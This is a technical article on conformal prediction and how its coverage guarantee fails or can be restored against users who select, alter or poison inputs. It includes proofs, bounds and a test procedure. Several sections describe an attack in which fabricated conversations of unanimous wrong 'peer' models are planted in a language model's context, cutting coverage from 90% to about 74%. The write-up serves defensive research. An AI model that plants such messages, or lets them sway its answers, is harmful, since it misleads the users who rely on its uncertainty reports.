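# Conformal prediction and other uncertainty guarantees against adversarial users

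## How conformal prediction earns its guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for expressing how uncertain a predictive model is about its answers. It returns a set of answers instead of one, and the set contains the true answer with a probability that the operator chooses beforehand, such as 90%. It works with any model and assumes nothing about the shape of the data's distribution. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik described an early form in 1998, and Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, now the most widely used variant, in 2002. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the history and the proofs.

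The method makes one assumption, which is roughly that a new case comes from the same source as the cases the operator used to tune the method. A loan applicant who rewrites an application to suit the lender's model breaks that assumption, and so does a spammer who rewords a message until the filter lets it through. How much damage they do depends on exactly where the construction relies on the assumption.

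### From scores to a set

Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions and gives each option a probability. Those probabilities may be badly wrong, since ordinary training doesn't ensure that options rated at 80% are right 80% of the time. Split conformal prediction corrects for this with a calibration set of n labelled cases that the operator held back from training.

The operator first picks a score, a number s(x, y) that measures how badly the candidate answer y fits the input x. A common choice is one minus the model's probability for y. The operator then computes the score of the correct answer for each of the n calibration cases, which gives the numbers S₁, …, Sₙ. If α is the error rate the operator will tolerate, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these numbers, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. For a new input x, the prediction set C(x) consists of every answer whose score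 is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90, and the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Say that this score happens to be 0.80. The rule then amounts to keeping every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.20. Here is what it does to three four-option questions, with invented probabilities:

| Question | Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Scores | Prediction set |
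|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.93, 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.07, 0.96, 0.98, 0.99 | A |
| Harder | 0.55, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | A, B |
| Hopeless | 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 | 0.72, 0.74, 0.76, 0.78 | A, B, C, D |

The last row is a trivial set, which contains every possible answer and so carries no information. Trivial sets also occur when the calibration set is too small. With eight cases and α = 0.1, the formula sets the threshold at the ninth smallest score, but there are only eight scores. By convention, the threshold is then set to infinity, so the prediction set includes every answer. The method needs at least nine calibration cases to exclude any answer at α = 0.1, and at least 99 at α = 0.01.

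### Why the set contains the truth

Write Xₙ₊₁ for the new input and Yₙ₊₁ for its true answer. The guarantee is

P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − α,

and the probability on the left is the coverage. It holds if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not change when someone reorders them. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, although they are not independent: an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely, but every order of the cards is as likely as every other.

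*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives a short proof for the case in which no two scores are equal. Let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the new case's true answer, which is a fixed number even though nobody can compute it until the true answer is known. By construction, the prediction set contains the true answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is at or below the threshold, which is the k-th smallest calibration score. That happens exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores, meaning the n calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ itself. So far the proof relies only on counting, so it holds for any data, including data chosen by an adversary.

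This is the only step that uses exchangeability. If every order of the n + 1 cases is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to n + 1. The chance that its rank is k or lower is therefore k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. In the example, this chance is 90/100, exactly the target. Rounding can raise coverage above the target by at most 1/(n + 1), and ties between scores can raise it further but cannot lower it.

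This argument does not depend on the quality of the model. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were pure noise, the method would return a random set of answers just large enough to contain the truth as often as promised. It does require the operator to fix the score before looking at the calibration cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an exercise in which an operator has two models and keeps the one that made smaller errors on the calibration set. Because the model was chosen for its results on those cases, it has an advantage on them that it will not have on the new one. The ranks are then no longer equally likely, and the guarantee lapses even without an adversary.

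### What the average leaves out

The 90% is an average over both the new cases that might arrive and the calibration sets the operator might have collected. An operator usually has only one calibration set, and its coverage may be above or below 90%. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution (exchangeability alone is not enough) and the scores have no ties, a calibration set's long-run coverage on new cases follows a known distribution. For n = 99 and α = 0.1, this is Beta(90, 10), which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so about two in three calibration sets will give coverage between 87% and 93%.

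About 46% of calibration sets of this size leave the system below 90% coverage, which may be too many for an operator who has promised a client 90%. The operator can calibrate to a slightly stricter target than the one promised. Taking the 94th smallest score instead of the 90th lowers that share to about 6%, but makes the prediction sets larger. Collecting more cases also helps, though slowly, because the spread in coverage shrinks with the square root of n. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes. With that many, coverage typically stays between 88% and 92%.

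The coverage guarantee is an average over new cases, so it can hold even when the prediction sets always miss the truth for a small group. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B, and the prediction sets always contain the truth for group A and never for group B. Coverage is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%, so the guarantee holds, but it is worthless to anyone in group B. Coverage averaged over all cases is called marginal coverage, while coverage for one group or one particular input is called conditional coverage. Split conformal prediction does not guarantee conditional coverage.

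An operator who can name the groups in advance can get a guarantee for each one by computing a separate threshold from that group's own calibration cases, because the rank argument then holds within each group. Each group needs enough cases, and at α = 0.1 a group with fewer than nine gets trivial sets. A guarantee for every single input is generally impossible without making the sets useless.

The 90% describes the procedure over many repetitions, not the particular set on the screen, but people often misread it. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, found applied papers that describe split conformal prediction as a "personalized" measure of uncertainty. The same mistake is common with 95% confidence intervals. It matters in practice here because a patient from group B would be relying on a figure that came from other people's cases.

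### Coverage means little without set size

A rule that always returns every possible answer has 100% coverage. A rule that returns every possible answer with probability 90%, and an empty set otherwise, has exactly 90% coverage, even conditional on each input, without using the input at all. Coverage alone doesn't distinguish these rules from a good one, so it has to be reported with the average set size.

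*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports both coverage and average set size. On photographs of everyday objects, with 20 possible labels, the sets had 94.1% coverage and an average size of 1.68. On Reddit comments, with ten possible emotions, they had 91.8% coverage and an average size of 2.49. The coverage is valuable because the sets ruled out most of the labels in both cases.

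Coverage can hold steady under attack because the prediction sets include nearly every possible answer. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, attacked language models that answer four-option questions and measured how far coverage fell on the questions an attacker would target. Under one popular score, which adds up the model's probabilities from the most likely option down to the candidate answer, coverage moved by no more than six points in either direction. But the sets under this score contained 4.0 of the four options on average, and an attack cannot remove the correct answer from a set that contains every option. The same could be true of any defence that reports steady coverage under attack.

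An operator wants small sets on easy inputs and large sets on hard ones, and two methods with the same average set size can differ greatly in how well they do this. Plotting how often each size occurs is a quick first check. Measuring coverage separately for each set size is a better one.

### What people do with prediction sets

One use of a prediction set is to show it to a person who then decides. Hullman and colleagues collect reports of how people use these sets. Some form their own judgement first and then check whether it is in the set, while others consider only the options in the set. Clinicians described using sets to rule out a condition that would make a treatment dangerous, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital. The set does not show which of its members are more likely, so unlike a well-calibrated probability, it does not identify a single best decision.

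Conformal prediction sets seem to help people with labelling. Cresswell and colleagues ran a randomised trial on three labelling tasks, giving participants no assistance, the model's top three labels, or a conformal prediction set. They matched the coverage of both kinds of set, so the main difference was that the conformal sets grew and shrank with the model's uncertainty. On all three tasks, people were more accurate with the conformal sets than with the fixed three labels, but they were not always faster than people working unaided.

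The other use leaves the decision to a program. A system can act on its own when the prediction set has one member and hand the case to a person when it has more, a rule that Hu and Su take from earlier work by Wang and colleagues. With one minus the probability as the score, and nobody interfering, their system acted on 44.6% of questions. With the score that produced near-trivial sets, it acted on 4.5%, which is safe only because the system rarely acts. A system with several candidates left may also ask the user a question to narrow them down, which gives the user another chance to lie.

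Rules that let a system act alone when a prediction set has one member rely on those sets being accurate, which the coverage guarantee does not ensure. Suppose half of all prediction sets have one member and contain the truth 82% of the time, while the rest contain it 98% of the time. Overall coverage is 90%, yet the system is wrong in 18% of the cases where it acts alone. Research on abstention, where a model either gives one answer or declines, addresses this error rate directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) aims to control the error rate among the answers the system gives. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that because the operator can see whether the model answered, the useful probability is that of being right given that it did. The equivalent figure for a system that acts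 on one-member sets is its accuracy on those sets, which is more useful for judging it than overall coverage.

### Drift, and a user who moves second

Exchangeability also fails without an adversary. When a hospital buys a new scanner, or the mix of customer questions changes with the season, new cases stop resembling the calibration set. The ranks are then no longer equally likely, and coverage may fall. But this drift does not depend on the threshold. It may make the true answers' scores worse or better, and the operator can often estimate it from recent data. Hullman and colleagues mention methods that weight calibration cases according to what is known about the shift, and methods that adjust the threshold as misses occur.

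The guarantee can fail when a user picks the test case after the operator has fixed the threshold. In the running example, the threshold is 0.80. Suppose a user finds a question on which the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.10. That answer's score is 0.90, which is above the threshold, so the prediction set leaves it out. If the user submits a hundred more questions like it, coverage on them is zero, even though the model and the calibration cases haven't changed. The proof relies on the new score being equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, but the user's choice ensures that it ranks 91 or higher.

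Even a user with no hostile intent can break the guarantee. In an earlier study of prediction sets, the experimenters hand-picked images to show cases where the model's first guess was wrong, and Cresswell and colleagues note that this alone invalidated the coverage guarantee. If the same people had picked the calibration cases the same way, the new case would again be one of n + 1 alike, and the proof would hold. But a user who acts after calibration can choose a case based on its score and the threshold, as Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025) stress in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*. Nobody could have chosen the calibration cases that way, because the threshold did not yet exist.

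## Stating what the user can change, and what can then be guaranteed

No method can guarantee coverage against a user who can pick any cases after calibration, unless its prediction sets are uninformative. An operator who wants a useful guarantee must therefore first specify what the user can change, by how much, and what the user knows.

### Five things a user may control

| What the user controls | Example | Limit to write down |
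|---|---|---|
| Which cases arrive | A student submits only the questions the model got wrong last week | How many times likelier any case can become than it was in calibration |
| The input itself | A spammer rewords a message | A perturbation budget (the largest change under a stated distance), or what a change costs the user |
| The surrounding context | Someone plants messages in the conversation that the model reads | Who can write there, and how much |
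| Answers to the system's questions | A patient denies smoking | The number of false answers, or the answer scripts (fixed rules for replying) that a user might follow |
| Feedback labels | A seller reports correct fraud warnings as mistakes | The share of false labels among those that enter the calibration set |

An operator can describe the changes users might make to an input by their maximum size or by the effort they take. A maximum size assumes nothing about motives, so any change within it may happen. A description based on effort assumes that users change their inputs only when a better decision is worth the effort. Either description has to fit the real users. A maximum of three altered characters suits typing errors, but it is of little use against a spammer whose software rewrites the whole message effortlessly.

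What counts as the input also matters. Hu and Su gave language models questions like those used in calibration, but added a fabricated conversation in which other models unanimously gave a wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. An operator whose perturbation budget covered only the text of the question would have measured no change, because the conversation was added outside that text.

The operator also has to state what the user knows. The user might know the true answer, the score or the threshold, or might see only the prediction sets. Hu and Su's attacker doesn't know the model's internals or the calibration data, but acts after the operator has fixed the threshold. Keeping the threshold secret is weak protection, because a user who sees the model's probabilities next to its prediction sets can soon work it out. When cases arrive in a sequence, the operator should also say whether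 the adversary is oblivious, meaning it chooses the whole sequence in advance, or adaptive, meaning it reacts to what the system does.

Csillag and colleagues also assume that a user changes the input but not the true answer, which is easy to leave unstated. The assumption holds for a spammer, whose message is still spam after rewording. It holds less clearly for a loan applicant who pays off a credit card to get a better score from the lender's model, because paying it off may also make the applicant a safer borrower.

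### Choosing which cases to submit

Suppose 1,000 cases are equally likely in calibration, and the prediction sets miss the truth on 100 of them. A user who submits only those 100 gets zero coverage.

Finding them takes some knowledge of the true answers. When Hu and Su ranked questions by the probability the model gave to the correct option, coverage on the bottom tenth was 13.4% before any attack. Ranking by the system's reported confidence needs no answer key, but it was useless for selection alone. Coverage on the least confident tenth was 92.2%, presumably because the prediction sets are larger there.

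But an attacker could use the same ranking to choose which questions to attack. Adding the fabricated conversation to the least confident tenth lowered coverage there by 40 percentage points, to 51.9%, while attacking a random tenth lowered it by 14. An attacker who saw only the prediction sets and targeted the largest lowered coverage by 38 points. One who never queried the system and ranked the questions with an outside model lowered it by 36. When the attacker altered only the least confident tenth, overall coverage was still 86.0%, so an operator watching the average would have seen little wrong.

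A limit on selection gives a limit on the damage. Let P be the distribution of calibration cases and Q the distribution of the cases the user submits, and suppose that no case is more than Γ times as likely under Q as under P. Fix the calibration set, and with it the threshold. Let M be the collection of cases on which the prediction set misses the truth. Adding up the probabilities of the cases in M gives

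Q(M) ≤ Γ × P(M).

Averaged over calibration sets, P(M) is at most α, so miscoverage, the chance that the prediction set misses the truth, is at most Γα. The inequality Q(M) ≤ ΓP(M) holds for each calibration set separately, so the user may pick Q after seeing the threshold. The argument requires the calibration cases to be independent draws from P, which is a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability.

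With Γ = 5 and α = 0.1, up to 50% of the sets can miss. This happens if a user makes each of the 100 failing cases five times as likely, so that they make up half of all submissions, and spreads the other half over the remaining 900. Calibrating at α/Γ = 0.02 brings miscoverage back to at most 5 × 0.02, or 10%. This requires at least 49 calibration cases, by the same calculation that gave nine at α = 0.1.

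| Γ | Worst miscoverage if α = 0.1 | Level that restores 90% coverage | Fewest calibration cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.10 | 9 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.05 | 19 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.02 | 49 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.01 | 99 |

With only the minimum 49 cases, the threshold is the largest calibration score, so one mislabelled case can inflate every prediction set. The 90% coverage is also an average over calibration sets. If the scores have no ties, a user with Γ = 5 could push miscoverage above 10% for about 37% of calibration sets of this size.

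Γ is hard to estimate from data, but an operator can sometimes derive it from what the user can do. Suppose a broker receives m ordinary applications and forwards the one that suits the broker best. The chance that the forwarded case lies in M is at most the chance that at least one of the m does, which is at most m × P(M). So Γ is at most m. For m = 5, miscoverage in the running example is at most 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, compared with the bound's 50%. There is no useful Γ for a user who can resubmit one known failure without limit, which is a good reason to restrict repeats.

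### Why no method covers every input

As Γ grows, the operator has to calibrate to an error rate closer to zero. In the limit, the user may submit any input as often as they like, and overall coverage is only as good as coverage on the worst single input. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a method with the promised coverage at every input would keep it under any change in the mix of inputs.

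Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that such a method is useless without assumptions about the data. They showed that when answers are numerical and inputs are continuous, so that no exact input has a positive probability, the prediction intervals must have infinite expected length. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof that works for any kind of answer.

For any input x and any answer y, however absurd, we can construct a doctored data source that produces the pair (x, y) with a tiny probability ε and otherwise draws from the real source. The real source practically never produces exactly x, so under the doctored source the true answer at x is always y. A method that guarantees coverage at every input, for every source, must therefore include y in its prediction set at x with probability at least 1 − α when its calibration cases come from the doctored source.

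But n calibration cases from the doctored source contain the planted pair with probability at most nε. If they don't contain it, they are indistinguishable from n real cases. So on real data, the method must include y at x with probability at least 1 − α − nε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, that probability is at least 1 − α.

The argument applies to wrong answers as well as right ones, so the prediction set includes each wrong answer at least 1 − α of the time too. With four options and α = 0.1, the average set has at least 3.6 members. That is no smaller than the average under the all-or-nothing rule, which returns every answer 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. The proof covers every source with continuous inputs, however smooth, because the method has to guard against a spike that the calibration set could not have revealed. Free text isn't strictly continuous, but long messages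 almost never repeat, so in practice the calibration set tells an operator just as little about any particular message.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies the weaker goal of coverage on every group of inputs that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A user who submits only members of such a group makes each member at most 1/δ times as likely as it is in the population, so the earlier argument applies with Γ = 1/δ, and calibrating at αδ is enough. For 95% coverage on every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients, the operator would need 99.5% coverage overall.

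That is a crude remedy, and one might hope for a cleverer method with smaller sets. For numerical answers and continuous inputs, Barber and colleagues proved that there is essentially none. Let L(p) be the shortest average interval length that achieves coverage p when the data's distribution is fully known. Any method that meets the weaker goal for every distribution has an average length of at least the smallest value, over c between 0 and 1, of

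(1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ).

This is the length an operator gets by calibrating at αδ when c = 1, and by using the all-or-nothing rule when c = 0. Values in between mix the two. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites the result as evidence that the problem stays hard even under relaxed goals. If the user may concentrate on any group of a given size, calibrating at the stricter level, αδ, is close to the best an operator can do.

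### Naming the groups in advance

The impossibility comes from trying to protect every conceivable group. An operator who names a modest number of groups beforehand and gives each its own threshold gets a much stronger guarantee from the same data. Coverage then holds within every group, and therefore under any mix of groups. It still holds if a user submits only cases from the hardest group, provided the user does not also select which cases to submit within that group.

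If the user selects cases within a group, the Γα bound applies inside that group, with Γ measuring how much likelier a case has become relative to the rest of its group. Finer groups give the user less room to select, but they also leave fewer calibration cases for each threshold. Suppose an operator divides 1,000 calibration cases evenly among 20 groups, so that each has 50. Coverage then varies from one threshold to the next with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, and the lowest coverage among the 20 groups will typically be about 82%. A user who discovers which group has the lowest coverage can submit cases only from that group. The operator can allow for this by calibrating each group to a stricter level or by using fewer groups.

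Groups can also be defined by the true label. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a version with one threshold for each possible label, computed from the calibration cases with that label. The operator doesn't know the true label of a new case, so the method compares each candidate label's score with that label's threshold. Coverage holds separately for every true label, so a fraud detector keeps its guarantee when criminals flood it with fraudulent cases, as long as those cases are otherwise typical of fraud. A label with fewer than about 1/α calibration cases ends up in every prediction set.

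Where groups overlap, Barber and colleagues use the largest threshold among the groups that contain the input, with a small correction. How many groups an operator can use depends on how flexibly the groups can divide the data. The standard measure of this flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can separate in every possible way. If the VC dimension is far below δn/log²(n), where n is the number of calibration cases, the intervals are close to the best ones of the same form. If the groups can separate almost any 2n + 2 points in every way, where n now counts all the labelled data, Barber and colleagues recover the discouraging length bound. This result applies to a version of the guarantee that must hold for all exchangeable data.

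The groups have to be defined by something the user can't alter. Suppose self-employed applicants have a threshold of 0.95 and salaried ones a threshold of 0.70. A self-employed applicant whose true outcome scores 0.85 is covered, but loses coverage by claiming to be salaried. If applicants can switch groups, the operator has to apply the largest threshold among the groups the applicant could have come from.

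Separate thresholds don't help when an attack moves scores within every group. Hu and Su calibrated each of their four models separately. Under the fabricated conversation, three still had coverage of only 61%, 72% and 74%, while the fourth met the 90% target.

### When the user brings something new

The Γα bound fails if the user submits inputs that never occurred in calibration, because their likelihood has grown by an infinite factor. The total variation distance still gives a bound in that case. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If P and Q are a distance d apart, the probability of missing the truth changes by at most d, so coverage is at least 1 − α − d.

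Suppose 10% of a system's traffic comes from an attacker the operator knows nothing about, and the rest is ordinary. Then d is at most 0.1, so with a 90% target, coverage over all traffic is at least 80%. A direct calculation gives a tighter bound of 81%, since 90% of the traffic still has 90% coverage. Coverage on the attacker's submissions may be zero.

The same four statisticians proved a more general bound. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, make no assumption about how the cases relate to one another. They take the sequence of n calibration cases followed by the new case, swap the new case with calibration case i, and let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the original sequence and the swapped one. For ordinary split conformal prediction,

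coverage ≥ 1 − α − (d₁ + … + dₙ)/(n + 1).

If the cases are exchangeable, swapping two of them does not change their joint distribution, so every dᵢ is zero and the usual guarantee holds. If they are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two swapped cases.

Barber and colleagues also show that measuring the distances on the scores, instead of on the raw cases, is enough. This matters because raw inputs such as photographs differ in thousands of ways, and the distance between them can be close to its maximum of 1. If a user changes only the background of a photograph and no score changes, coverage does not fall.

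The operator can also give larger weights to the calibration cases they trust more when computing the threshold. The bound then weights the distances in the same way. On Australian electricity data, Barber and colleagues used weights that shrink by 1% per step into the past. Coverage rose from 85.2% to 89.0%, against a target of 90%, and the intervals became about 7% wider. This works for gradual drift because recent cases resemble the next one. An attacker's case may resemble none of them, and Barber and colleagues acknowledge that no method, including theirs, can then guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

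Lowering α raises guaranteed coverage more under the Γα bound than under the total variation bound. In the example with Γ = 5, half of the user's submissions are failing cases, compared with a tenth in calibration, so the total variation distance is 0.4. At α = 0.1, both bounds guarantee 50% coverage. Calibrating at α = 0.02 raises the guarantee to 90% under the Γα bound but only to 58% under the total variation bound, which cannot guarantee more than 60% at any α. An operator who can justify a value for Γ should therefore use the Γα bound.

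Barber and colleagues also give a multiplicative bound, which suits the last row of the table of user powers, where users corrupt the feedback used for calibration. Suppose each calibration case is genuine with probability 1 − ε and otherwise comes from an arbitrary source, while the new case is genuine. Genuine cases are then at most 1/(1 − ε) times as likely at test time as in calibration, and miscoverage is at most α/(1 − ε). If one label in five is false, a 10% miss rate can grow to 12.5%. That increase is surprisingly small, but the theorem requires independent cases, so it doesn't cover users who adapt their false labels to the rest of the calibration set.

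### Reweighting, when the shift holds still

Under covariate shift, some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the relation between input and answer stays the same. Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to restore the full 1 − α coverage when the operator knows how the mix of inputs will change.

Let w(x) be how many times more likely the input x is at test time than in calibration. Each calibration case gets the weight w(Xᵢ), and the new case gets the weight w(Xₙ₊₁) and a score of infinity. The operator divides each weight by the total, then adds up the weights in order from the lowest score to the highest. The threshold is the first score at which the sum reaches 1 − α. When all the weights are equal, this is the same as the ordinary rule.

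Suppose the calibration set has 80 short questions and 20 long ones, representative of their source, and the system is about to move to a site where the proportions are reversed. Short questions get a weight of 0.25 and long ones a weight of 4. The 20 long questions now carry 80% of the weight, so they largely determine the threshold. Weighting reduces precision, since the 100 weighted cases are equivalent to about 31 equally weighted ones. If the new input's own weight is more than a fraction α of the total, the threshold is infinite and the prediction set is trivial. With these calibration weights and α = 0.1, that would happen for any type of input more than about 11 times as common at the new site as at the original source.

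All this depends on a single, fixed test distribution that the operator knows or can estimate well, and an attacker need not provide one. If the operator reweights towards long questions, the attacker can look for questions where the new threshold gives the lowest coverage. The attacker can even do harm by going back to ordinary behaviour, because the weights are then wrong. Barber and colleagues point out that reweighting by an assumed shift carries no guarantee when the shift is absent, but weights chosen without looking at the data keep the full coverage guarantee when the cases are exchangeable.

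Hu and Su reach a similar conclusion about planted messages. If the input is the question alone, its distribution hasn't changed, so every weight is 1 and reweighting does nothing. If the input includes the conversation, the operator needs the likelihood ratio between attacked and clean conversations. The attacker can change that ratio by writing new messages after seeing any estimate of it, so better estimation would not solve the problem.

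### Calibrating on the worst score

A user who changes the input calls for another approach. Write A(x) for the set of all inputs into which a user can turn x, including x itself. Csillag and colleagues keep split conformal prediction as it is, except that they replace each calibration score by the worst one the user could have caused:

S*ᵢ = the largest value of s(x′, Yᵢ) over all x′ in A(Xᵢ).

(If there is no largest value, the least upper bound takes its place.) The threshold t* is the k-th smallest of these worst scores, with the same k as before.

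The proof is the rank argument again. Let S*ₙ₊₁ be the worst score of the new case, computed from its original input and true answer. Every worst score comes from its own case by the same fixed rule. If the original cases are exchangeable, then so are the worst scores, and S*ₙ₊₁ is at or below t* with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever that happens, every altered input x′ in A(Xₙ₊₁) satisfies

s(x′, Yₙ₊₁) ≤ S*ₙ₊₁ ≤ t*,

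so the prediction set for x′ contains the true answer. This covers all allowed changes at once. It therefore makes no difference whether the user picks one at random or picks the most damaging one after studying the threshold. Csillag and colleagues describe changes as functions that do not depend on the threshold, and deal with a user who knows it by adding to the list the change such a user would make for each possible threshold.

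In the running example, the ordinary threshold was 0.80. Suppose a user can lower the model's probability for the correct answer by up to 0.05 on any case. Each worst-case score is then 0.05 above the clean one, the threshold becomes 0.85, and the rule keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. For an unaltered question with probabilities 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, the set grows from two options to three. Honest users get the larger sets too, because the operator can't distinguish them from adversarial users.

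The same method covers other kinds of interference if the operator defines A(x) to match. For a medical form with three yes-or-no questions and at most one lie, each case has four possible versions. If the true diagnosis scores 0.30 on the honest form and 0.45, 0.82 and 0.35 on the other three, calibration uses the worst score, 0.82. For planted messages, A(x) contains every conversation the attacker could write. Unless the limits on those conversations are tight, the worst scores will be close to the maximum and the prediction sets will include almost every possible answer.

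Worst scores protect against altered inputs, but the original cases must still be exchangeable. If the user both selects and alters cases, the two remedies must be combined. If the calibration cases are independent and selection makes no original case more than Γ times as likely, then selection raises the probability that S*ₙ₊₁ exceeds t* by at most a factor of Γ. Calibrating the worst scores at α/Γ therefore restores coverage of 1 − α.

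In practice, the worst score is hard to find because nobody can check every rewording of a message. If a search misses the most damaging one, the calibration scores are too low, and the threshold may be too. The operator can instead use any number that is certain to be at least as large as the worst score, as long as it is computed by the same rule for every case. Randomized smoothing and formal verifiers provide such numbers, but they make the prediction sets even larger.

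The operator may also have the wrong list of changes. Csillag and colleagues show that if users do something not on the list, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between what they do and the nearest listed change, averaged over inputs. For deterministic changes, the distance is 1 wherever the two results differ, so the bound soon becomes useless. They recommend listing randomised changes, which overlap with more of what users might do. That helps with honest modelling errors, but an adversary who knows the list can look for changes far from everything on it.

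### Correcting the incoming input instead

The operator can also leave the calibration unchanged and account for tampering when a case arrives. Let t be the ordinary threshold from clean calibration cases, and let x′ be the input the system receives. For each candidate answer y, the operator finds the smallest value of s(x, y) over all original inputs x that the user could have turned into x′. This is the best score y could have had before tampering. The operator includes y in the prediction set if this score is at or below t.

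The guarantee holds because the real original input is among those considered. The smallest value for the true answer is therefore no larger than its clean score, which is at or below t with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee again holds even if the user knows the threshold, and if the smallest value can't be computed exactly, a lower bound on it can safely be used instead.

If every score can move by the same amount, the two versions give the same sets. In the example, subtracting 0.05 from each candidate's score and comparing with 0.80 is the same as comparing the original score with 0.85. The versions differ when scores can move more for some inputs than for others. Worst-score calibration raises a single threshold for everyone, including people whose inputs an attacker could hardly affect. The test-side version enlarges the set only when the scores near the received input vary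 enough to bring in another candidate. It can also use a different budget for each request, such as zero for a document that arrives directly from a bank and more for text the applicant typed.

Worst-score calibration computes one bound for each calibration case, all before deployment. The test-side version computes its bounds while the user waits, one for each candidate answer, so a system with 20 possible labels must compute 20 bounds per query.

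## Testing how far an existing guarantee can be pushed down

All these repairs enlarge prediction sets, usually for honest users too. Before adopting one, an operator can measure how much coverage the current system loses when a user manipulates it. The test needs labelled cases from outside the calibration set and a way to apply the manipulation to them.

### Running the test

1. Compute the threshold from clean calibration cases, as in normal service, and freeze it.
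2. Score every test case twice, once as it arrived and once after the manipulation.
3. Compare coverage before and after, on all test cases and on those an attacker would pick.
4. Compare the average set size as well.
5. Reshuffle the labelled cases into new calibration and test sets, and repeat many times.

Freezing the threshold is the easiest step to get wrong. If the operator manipulates the calibration cases in the same way as the test cases, the two are exchangeable again, and coverage stays near the target however strong the attack is. That design measures how much a defence enlarges the prediction sets, not how much coverage a system calibrated on clean data would lose.

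To find the cases an attacker would pick, the operator should rank them by something the attacker can see, such as the system's reported confidence, and choose the ranking before looking at the results. Searching many groups for the one with the lowest coverage, then reporting that coverage from the same data, exaggerates the loss. Estimates from small groups are also noisy. If coverage on the attacker's chosen tenth is around 50%, estimating it to within 5 points takes about 400 cases in that tenth, or about 4,000 test cases in all.

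Reshuffling makes the result less dependent on an unusually lucky or unlucky calibration set. It takes little compute when the manipulation doesn't depend on the threshold, because the operator can reuse stored scores. But it adds no new cases, so even thousands of splits of 300 questions provide evidence only about those 300 questions.

If a manipulation can vary in strength, the operator should test several strengths. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, held the threshold fixed and varied how much an attacker could change each pixel of an image. Coverage fell as this limit rose, so good coverage at one limit doesn't imply good coverage at a higher one. Their attack takes a single step towards a worse prediction, and attacks that search longer may reduce coverage further at the same limit.

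### Counting the cases that cross the threshold

Scoring each case twice also shows where the lost coverage comes from. Let t be the frozen threshold, s the score of a case's true answer without the manipulation, and s′ its score with it. Then

coverage before − coverage after = P(s ≤ t < s′) − P(s′ ≤ t < s).

The first term on the right is the share of cases the manipulation pushes out of their prediction sets, and the second is the share it pulls in. Cases that stay on the same side of the threshold cancel. The identity follows from counting alone, so it holds for any manipulation and any threshold.

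Hu and Su applied it to the language models they had put under pressure from fabricated peers. When the models answered alone, the prediction sets contained the correct answer on 901 of every 1,000 questions. When the peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, 198 of these sets lost the correct answer and 32 others gained it, which left 735. The gains were small here, but in other cases they can hide the losses. When the peers unanimously gave the correct answer, coverage rose by about 3 points, although nearly 4% of questions lost the correct answer from their sets, because about 7% gained it.

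A manipulation reduces coverage only if it raises a true answer's score past the threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, raising the score from 0.30 to 0.79 leaves coverage unchanged, while raising it from 0.79 to 0.81 removes the true answer from the prediction set. The cases just inside the threshold are therefore the easiest to push out, and an attacker gains nothing by manipulating those already outside it.

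### Language models among unanimous peers

Hu and Su's main experiment used four open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Each model first answered alone. It then saw the same question with six short messages from supposed peers, who were all wrong, divided, or all correct. Each of these three versions had a variant in which one peer held a position of authority, which makes six conditions. Hu and Su calibrated on the solo answers, averaged over 2,000 random half-and-half splits, and repeated the experiment with three different draws of the messages. Without the authority cue, the results were:

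| Peers' answers | Coverage at a 90% target | Coverage at a 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| No peers | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| All wrong | 73.9% | 86.4% |
| Divided | 94.2% | 98.9% |
| All correct | 94.1% | 99.8% |

Only unanimous wrong answers lowered coverage. Adding an authority figure made almost no difference. At the 90% target, coverage was 74.6% with the authority figure and 73.9% without.

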